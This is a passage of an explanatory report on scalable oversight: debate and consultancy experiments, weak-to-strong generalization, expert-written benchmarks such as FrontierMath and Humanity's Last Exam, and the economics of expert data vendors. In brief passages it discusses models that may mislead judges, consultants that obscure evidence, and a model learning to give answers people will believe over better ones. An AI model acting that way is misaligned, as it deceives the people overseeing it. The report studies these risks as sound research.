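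Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, as in the earlier study. In five, debaters and judge had the same information, and the judge's only disadvantage was being weaker in areas such as mathematics, logic and science. The last task combined text and images. The debaters were all Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

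Debate generally beat consultancy, but it did less well against a judge working alone. When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all but the weakest of them. All four still did best when they read the article.

| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
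| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

The two judges in the middle are the most informative, since they were weaker than the debaters but capable enough to follow them. Debate gave these judges little or no benefit.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A judge who always believes a consultant that is wrong half the time will score 50%, and the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study did only slightly better. Kenton and colleagues made the test more realistic by counting only cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant was right on 84% of the questions with no hidden article. The judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When the same model faced an opponent, the judges rejected far more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected some right ones.

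Consultancy matters as more than a baseline because it resembles ordinary use of a chat model, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that judges in human consultancies made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Debate sometimes failed because of the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 used questions that people had written to tempt models into common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, so the apparent failure of oversight was partly due to a faulty question.

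### Weak-to-strong generalization

All of these methods try to improve the supervisor's judgments. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead asked how much a strong model could learn from judgments that remained poor. They reasoned that a strong model may already know how to do a task from its training on large amounts of text, so the supervisor's labels need only show it which task to do. If the model picks up the general idea behind the labels and ignores their errors, it can outperform its supervisor. They called this weak-to-strong generalization.

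To test it, they used small models in place of human supervisors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy on new questions is the weak accuracy. Have it label a further set of questions, mistakes included.
2. Train a large model on those labels, and measure its accuracy against the correct answers. This is the weak-to-strong accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, estimates what the model can do when its supervisor makes no mistakes.

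Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the second step gets from the small model's accuracy towards the ceiling:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling, the large model's score when trained on correct labels, is 90%. Then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%. A model that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), used the same steps and measure.

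Burns and colleagues ran the procedure with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks, such as inference and sentiment analysis, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer.

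| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of an added technique |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size improved PGR, especially for larger students |
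| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The large models outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though they were trained to reproduce the supervisors' labels. The results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to what annotators do for chat models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models far beyond human ability.

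Training normally penalises a model whenever its prediction differs from the label, which pushes the student to copy even its supervisor's mistakes. The auxiliary confidence loss counters this by rewarding the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label. This helped most when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. It could make results slightly worse when they were close in ability, presumably because the supervisor was then more often right when the two disagreed.

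Imitation was a problem without this term. With unlimited data, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake, and its PGR would be zero. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned its supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to PGR. But finding that moment required the correct answers, so a supervisor without them could not have used this method.

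There was also no consistent trend as the gap between supervisor and student widened. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less on chess puzzles. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that results on an image-recognition task declined steadily as the supervisor fell further behind the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, traced the method's main limits to the quality of the weak model and to overtraining on its labels. Labels from a poor supervisor can therefore be more useful than one might expect, but they do not replace labels from a good one.

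### How far the analogy holds

A small language model is a convenient substitute for a human supervisor because it is cheap and fast, but it may make different kinds of mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students were less likely to repeat their supervisors' errors, perhaps because one model's errors are hard for another to learn. Human errors may be easier to learn, because language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing and can become very good at predicting what people will think. A model trained on human labels might then learn to give the answer a person would believe, even when it could give a better one. If so, the experiments understated the danger of imitation.

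The tasks may also have been too familiar, because the large models' pretraining text probably contained similar questions along with people's correct answers. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human range, so these might be harder for a supervisor to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing image models that had seen no category labels in pretraining. These models still did much better than the weak classifier that supervised them.

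It is unclear how well debate works when models try to mislead. Developers had trained the debaters in both 2024 studies partly to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. The original worry was about training models to win approval, but few of these experiments included that step. Kenton and colleagues prompted their debaters rather than training them, and Burns and colleagues trained reward models but did not use them to train a chat model. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic on human ratings, but did not test whether its help led to a better coding model because they considered that experiment too expensive.

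In every experiment, the researchers could also measure success only on questions that somebody could already answer. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys, and Khan and colleagues chose questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against the correct labels during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this difficulty is inherent in scalable oversight, because the tasks that call for it are by definition hard for people to evaluate. It also asks what overseers should do if a system trained this way appears to misbehave, since they may be seeing a fault in the system or failing to understand a correct decision.

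### Better labels do not supply harder questions

An annotator's two jobs are to know the right answer and to write items that the model fails. The experiments from 2021 to 2024 mostly studied the first job. Bowman, Burns, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues each took most or all of their questions from existing collections. Kenton and colleagues included questions from GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions written by domain experts.

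Researchers who needed new and harder material paid people to make it. Annotators wrote the misleading summaries for Saunders and colleagues, and contractors inserted the bugs for CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues suggested that models might eventually learn to insert realistic errors themselves, but left this to future work.

Better judgment can still reduce the work of adversarial collection. A critic may help a checker notice that a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, and a debate may reveal a mistake in a model's answer that the question's writer missed. Both reduce the number of faulty items mistaken for model failures. Neither makes the model fail more often, so people still have to write just as many sound questions to find one failure. When weak-to-strong generalization works, it makes failures harder to find, because the student becomes more accurate while its supervisor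 gets no better at writing difficult questions.

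## 2023 to 2026: domain experts write harder tests and models pass them

Domain experts wrote three of the best-known tests of 2023 to 2025: GPQA (2023), which has science questions; FrontierMath (2024), which has original mathematics problems; and Humanity's Last Exam (2025), which covers more than a hundred subjects. By the end of 2026, models had saturated GPQA and the hardest part of FrontierMath, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was about 74%.

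### GPQA and the failures of outsiders

GPQA used people from several sciences to tell hard questions from faulty ones. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, recalled on a podcast that many experts reviewed each question and that they tried one another's questions. This showed, for example, that the chemistry questions were really hard for physicists. If other chemists agree with the answer key but capable physicists get the question wrong, the question is probably sound and the difficulty lies in the chemistry.

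The gap between the two groups is also useful for research on scalable oversight. In a sandwiching experiment, for example, physicists could judge a model's answers to chemistry questions, and chemists could then check the physicists' judgments.

GPQA came out at the end of 2023, before today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind, saturated some mathematics tests that people had expected to be hard. It also did much better than its predecessors on GPQA, but left room for improvement. Burnham thinks models only really saturated GPQA in the winter of 2025, two years after its release. That is a long time in this field, where the podcast's host said most tests last a few months and very good ones a year or two.

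People often describe the questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, as PhD-level science. The host doubted that a model can do all the science that someone with a PhD does just because it can answer these questions. Burnham claimed only that models with high scores can also answer similar questions.

### FrontierMath's first three tiers

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath test in November 2024, when the best models already scored over 90% on the usual mathematics tests. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the institute's work with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

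Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number or a matrix. The answers were large or complicated enough that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a researcher in the right branch of mathematics needs several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. Models may write and run programs, and may use up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, on each problem.

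Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who looked at some of the research-level problems, called them extremely challenging. He thought anyone without access to an expert in the area would need something like a graduate student from a related field to solve them, perhaps working with an AI model and algebra software. Epoch AI tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

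The original collection had 300 problems in three tiers. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI describes the tiers in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems but allows more advanced methods. Tier 2 corresponds to the later years of graduate study, and Tier 3 to the exploratory research problems that students meet early in a doctorate.

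Within a year, models had solved over half of the problems at least once. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports an October 2025 experiment in which Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times. Each extra run solved fewer new problems, and the total seemed to level off below 50%. Counting every run of every model, the share rose to 57%. Epoch AI guessed that those models would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited runs. The estimate did not cover later models.

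### Tier 4

Reasoning models were making the first three tiers less useful, so Epoch AI added a fourth in July 2025. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. According to henry, each author spent several weeks on a short research project in their own field and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer.

The best score at launch was about 5%. Five days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported it as 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. The two figures differ by less than one problem on a test of this size. All the models together had solved only three problems across all their runs, and in those cases they relied on true assumptions that they had not properly justified. A program that checks only the final answer cannot penalise this. Epoch AI wrote on the page of sample problems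 that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Scores on the original version rose steadily. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished problems (13%), and a second run brought its total to eight. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The results do not suggest that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage, although the company funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but a leak would produce the opposite pattern. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

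The problems contained far more mistakes than the early checks had suggested. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults connected with two Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI also found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen the whole collection for suspicious problems before mathematicians reviewed them. In a May notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

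Epoch AI's revised version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. So 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems (38%) needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of the 300 easier problems (43%), even though each Tier 4 problem had taken weeks of extra work.

On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Anthropic, which made Claude Fable 5, did not share OpenAI's access to the problems. Astra's score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, corresponds to one miss among the 41 unpublished problems. In September 2026, Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models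 had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that tracks test scores, lists a 29 September run in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%.

Such a small test cannot rank the leading models reliably either. A score of 90% on 41 problems has a standard error of nearly five points, so luck could account for the three-problem gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

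### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, collected questions for Humanity's Last Exam from nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) wanted a much harder test with the same breadth as MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues had used for sandwiching, because models were scoring over 90% on it. They intended the new test to be the last of its kind for academic questions with definite answers.

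One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another gives a verse from the Psalms in Hebrew and asks for every syllable that ends in a consonant, based on recent research into a medieval pronunciation tradition. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. About 14% include an image. Contributors had to supply a detailed solution with each question, and a quick internet search was not supposed to reveal the answer.

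The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prize money averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final public set, compared with about $1 in total for an Adversarial NLI item. But at least 1,950 of those questions won nothing, so most of the work was unpaid apart from the credit.

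This was large-scale adversarial collection. The platform tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. All the models had to fail if a question required an exact answer, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. GPT-4o also graded the models' answers against the contributor's key. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question to make a lucky answer less likely, for example by adding options.

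The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. Models failed about 13,000 of the questions, or 19%, which then went to human reviewers. The final public set contains 2,500 questions, or one for every 28 attempts. The true acceptance rate was higher, because the organisers also kept a private set to detect models that had been trained on the public questions. Specialists found it easier to write questions that models failed than crowdworkers had in 2021, when fewer than one question in 50 was a confirmed model error. The comparison is loose, since the 19% includes questions with faulty answer keys and contributors could revise a question until the models failed.

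Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields reviewed each question one to three times and suggested improvements. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers then chose the best questions. But reviewers did not have to check a contributor's whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many questions were too specialised for a quick check, and the filter had already removed those on which the models agreed with the answer key. Some wrong answers therefore got through, and after the release the organisers offered rewards for reports of major errors.

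Phan and colleagues then tested models on the finished set, including four that had served as filters for all the questions.

| Model | Used as a filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |

The filter models got some questions right because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Phan and colleagues chose not to remove these questions. They acknowledged that the low scores were partly due to the selection and warned against reading much into small changes near zero. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two newer reasoning models not used as filters, scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the questions without images.

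The models also gave wrong answers with great confidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence, which typically exceeded its accuracy by over 70 percentage points. A non-expert could not have used a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to believe.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would score above 50% by the end of 2025. They also planned an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approached the maximum score. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The use of tools makes the comparison with the early scores inexact, but it cannot account for most of the rise from 8%.

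### Whether costly tests last longer

Burnham presented GPQA as evidence that a test can outlast a major change in how models work if its builders spend enough on it. The experts and repeated reviews were expensive, he said, but worth the money. He expected some tests to last and others to fail. The host objected that some tests now cost millions of dollars and last only a year or two. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds tests at Epoch AI, agreed that costs rise as models improve, but argued that knowing what models can do also becomes more valuable. Burnham suggested comparing the budget for tests with the revenue of AI companies.

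| | GPQA | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | End of 2023 | July 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Work on each item | Expert author, many expert reviewers, trials on experts from other fields | Several weeks of research by the author, then review | Author's own time, trials on four to six models, one to three reviews that could skip long solutions |
| State in late 2026 | Saturated | Saturated | Best score 74.2%, with tools |
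| Time to saturation | About two years | 14 months | Not saturated after nearly two years |

In these three cases, more effort per item did not make a test last longer. Tier 4 took the most work per item, and models saturated it fastest. If each of its 50 problems took three weeks, professional mathematicians put about three years of full-time work into a test that was useful for 14 months. The test with the lightest review is the only one that models have not saturated.

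But the tests differ in too many other ways for this to be conclusive. GPQA's two years began before reasoning models existed, whereas Tier 4 was released when they were already available. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can check the final answer. Humanity's Last Exam is broader, so progress in mathematics alone could not have saturated it.

Faulty answer keys distort the comparison further, because they hold scores down and make a test seem to last longer. A model that solved all 50 problems in the original Tier 4 correctly might still have been marked wrong on as many as 19. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set of Humanity's Last Exam. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and 74.2% would be much closer to the maximum than it looks. Checking answers carefully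 can therefore shorten the time a test seems to last, though it also makes high scores more trustworthy.

Comparing FrontierMath's tiers removes some of these differences, since the same institute built them all. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers and 38% on Tier 4, before Epoch AI corrected the errors. Tier 4 took more effort to build and was harder, but the gap was modest. The builders also couldn't tell how long the problems would stay difficult, as their remark about decades shows.

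A test that takes a long time to write can also become too easy before it is finished, because models keep improving. Adamczewski had seen this while building MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but before he had finished it, models could already do many of the tasks he had created early on. Burnham recommended releasing a few difficult items first and changing course if models solve them. Adamczewski also hoped to save time by using AI for the technical work. He guessed, without much confidence, that it had doubled his own speed.

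Burnham argued that a test is useful even if models score 100% on the day of its release, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. This is a good defence of tests as measurements, but such a test is of little use to a developer who needs items that models fail. Burnham's institute has moved on to problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 such problems in mathematics, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any, scoring 3%.

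## 2024 to 2026: the market for expert data and what it costs

The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam worked mostly for the chance of a prize or co-authorship. AI developers also need a continual supply of expert material for training, and they buy it from expert data vendors, which recruit domain experts and sell the items and judgments those experts produce.

### What the vendors sell

Scale AI and Surge AI were early suppliers of this kind of work, hiring thousands of people to write and rate the sort of answers that made ChatGPT fluent. Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023, began by matching overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed course when AI developers kept asking it to find professionals who could produce training data. Turing also started in recruitment. *Mercor*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Turing as a marketplace for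 software engineers around the world. Another company, micro1, recruits and vets professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance.

At first the main product was the preference label, an annotator's judgment of which answer is better. According to Palazzolo in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, Mercor's contractors were still mainly rating a model's answers or showing it a better approach when the company's annualised revenue reached $100 million in 2025. Models trained on such ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable. Software was an exception, because a program can test whether code runs. AI developers wanted a similar test for work such as financial analysis or advertising copy, so they began to buy rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading answers that have no single correct form.

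凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how the work is divided. Some people write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and others use them to score a chatbot's answers or write an ideal answer that meets every criterion. Some also write out each step of their reasoning, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, for a model to learn from.

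Some customers want rubrics only for tasks that their model still fails. Workers then have to write these tasks, which the trade calls "stumpers", a form of adversarial collection. One retail specialist tried to make models fail by asking them to build dashboards for managing stock. It is often hard to guess where a model will fail. For example, a model that can pass an advanced physics exam may tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that don't connect.

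Other projects simulate a whole workplace. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams, gives them email accounts and calendars, and has them act out a business project. One team might play a mining company deciding whether to enter the data centre business, and produce a hundred or more documents. One worker recalled several 16-hour days of this work. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model working inside the imaginary company fails, and adds new rubrics and ideal answers.

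In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Mercor's experts write the tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune builds copies of the software in which a model attempts them (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). The vendor can spread the cost of each copy over many tasks, which it can't do with a preference label.

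### What experts earn

Hourly rates differ greatly between professions. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives rates that recruiters were advertising in October 2026, as reported by Bloomberg. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) takes a general range from Mercor's own website. The highest figure comes from medical research, where *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists to label data.

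| Work | Dollars per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriting, in a recruiter's advertisement | From 45 | 凤凰网 |
| All work on Mercor, average | Over 85 | Sacra |
| Experts on Mercor, the company's own range | 75 to over 200 | Lee |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Oncologists | Up to 500 | Unell and colleagues |

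These rates can be a misleading guide to earnings because the work is irregular. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 a week each, or about 11 hours of work at $85 an hour. One writer in the 凤凰网 feature lost her first project a few days after she started. On the next, hundreds of people competed for each batch of tasks as soon as a manager announced it.

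Pay also fell as the work got harder. The same writer later joined a project almost identical to her first, but now had to make the model fail as well as write the rubric. She had the same time per task and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly all the workers interviewed said that demands rose as projects went on, while time limits and pay fell. Mercor could replace people who fell behind because many graduates were looking for work. In August 2025, the job site Handshake had 16% fewer vacancies than a year earlier and 26% more applications per vacancy.

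To save on expert hours, developers often let one model grade another's answers and pay experts only to check how closely the grader's judgments match their own. Unell and colleagues developed a method for choosing which answers experts check. It draws 20 random samples and measures how well the grading model agrees with several other models on each. It then keeps the sample where that agreement is closest to the figure for the whole collection. The method matched the accuracy of an ordinary random sample with about a third fewer expert labels, and saved up to $1,042 on one medical dataset. It makes checking cheaper, but experts still have as much work to do writing hard items.

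### Mercor's revenue and valuation

Mercor's revenue shows how fast demand has grown. The table gives annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales projected over a full year. The June 2026 figure comes from Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, and the others are Sacra's estimates.

| Date | Annualised gross revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | |
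| September 2024 | | $250 million |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | |
| February 2025 | | $2 billion |
| October 2025 | | $10 billion |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | |
| November 2026 | | $20 billion |

Actual sales were much lower, as expected for a company growing this quickly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the 2026 revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a few buyers largely determine what experts' time is worth to Mercor.

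Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors, which is about two thirds of the total according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same financial documents. The daily payments reported in August are consistent with this share, since $4 million a day would come to $1.46 billion a year, which is two thirds of $2.2 billion.

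In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Riley (2026) points out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the sum includes a purchase of shares from employees and that Mercor has not disclosed how much of it is new capital. Foody (2026) wrote in the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on employee salaries.

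Mercor probably spends less on models than on people once its contractors, who are not employees, are included. Sacra counts a little over 400 full-time staff. If they earned an average of $300,000 each, which is only a guess, inference would cost about $360 million a year, or a quarter of what the contractors receive.

Scale AI, another vendor, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Demand also comes from China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies.

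### Whether human data costs more than computing power

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power for training the leading models of 2024. They calculated the labelling cost by adding up the estimated revenues of large vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The computing cost was the sum of the reported costs of the final training runs for that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

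The two totals cover different things. Vendors' revenue includes work for every customer and every model, finished or not, while the computing total covers only the final runs of selected models. It leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. These omissions make human data look relatively more expensive. The labelling total leaves out annotators whom the developers employ directly, which makes human data look relatively less expensive. Zhu and Kang state that they count only the marginal cost of computing, so the ratio is a poor guide to a developer's whole budget.

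They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor. The 88-fold figure can hardly be the growth in the market's total spending, because Sacra estimates that Mercor was earning at a rate of only $34.6 million a year at the end of 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI. It is more likely an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, which one small, fast-growing company could dominate.

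To support the ratio, Zhu and Kang looked at two models whose developers had published their training costs. MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000 to train with reinforcement learning on 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same price, human labels would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much. Even if $100 is ten times too high, the data would still cost more than the computing. But the developers did not necessarily pay people for any of these examples, since a model can also produce them. The figures are estimates of what human labels would have cost, and that cost gives developers a good reason to avoid using them.

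Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than 25 times Mercor's annualised revenue from all its customers. Much of that computing will serve users or run experiments, so the comparison does not refute the 2024 ratio for final training runs. But it does mean that the price of experts is unlikely to limit the largest developers, who could afford to pay far more for good items if enough people could write them.

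### The Benchmark Ceiling model

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic theory of why those items should become more expensive. In their model, a test score is the sum of an AI system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The noise shrinks as the test becomes more valid, and halving the validity quadruples the variance of the noise.

A test's validity is the weighted sum of how well each item tells the leading models apart. For one item, that is

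d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal and falls as they move apart, because an item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't show which models are better. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the item has leaked into training data or how much developers have tuned their models to it.

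As models improve, their capability c rises past the difficulty of the existing items, and the test's builders have to write harder ones. If C(θ) is the lowest cost of writing an item of difficulty θ, replacing an item that has become too easy costs about C(c). Esposito and Zhang assume that C is convex, so each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the one before. If the cost doubled with every step, for example, a new item would cost eight times as much after three steps.

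They justify the assumption by the scarcity of people who can write hard items. The work requires deep knowledge of a field, judgment that nobody can reduce to rules, and an understanding of how models fail and how to design a test. In their view, ten thousand weaker annotators cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, because the weaker annotators would mostly produce more easy or medium items. Private companies will also spend too little on tests, since regulators, researchers and customers benefit from a good test without paying for it.

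Esposito and Zhang studied pay records from micro1 covering more than 1,000 professionals. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was close to zero for routine tasks and 35 to 50% for workers in the top quarter by task difficulty and rarity of credentials. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The best-paid work included legal questions with no direct precedent and medical cases with unusual symptoms.

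The records support the claim that difficult work pays better, but they do not establish the cost curve. The theory is mainly about costs rising over time, which a difference in pay between easy and hard tasks in one period cannot show. A pay gap between the hardest and easiest quarters of tasks also cannot show that the curve bends upward, since a straight line would produce a gap too. Difficulty has no natural unit, so a curve that is convex on one scale may be straight on another. The records also give pay per hour, whereas the theory is about the cost of an item that still separates the best models. Those models may easily pass many of the tasks in micro1's hardest quarter.

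The premium has other possible causes. Freelancers usually get no paid leave or job security, and part of the 15 to 25% may make up for that. The difficulty score also includes the time a task takes, which makes it harder to separate the price of rare judgment from the price of long, tedious work. Esposito and Zhang report that a large gap remains after adjusting for completion time. The study describing the data in full was still in preparation when they published in May 2026, and the data came from a vendor with an interest in showing that expert labour is scarce and valuable.

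The theory also assumes that better authors can always write harder items if paid enough. It therefore doesn't allow for a point at which even the best specialists in a field can no longer write anything that the models fail. Beyond that point, more money would not help, at least if one person wrote each item unaided.

### Two explanations for the rising spending

Developers may be spending more because experts remain indispensable and an hour of their judgment is worth more when it goes into a better model. They may also be getting fewer useful items for each dollar. Vendors naturally prefer the first explanation. Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that, across the 29 benchmarks it covers, only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five test questions. That is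 a good reason to write more tests, but nobody has shown that current models would fail them.

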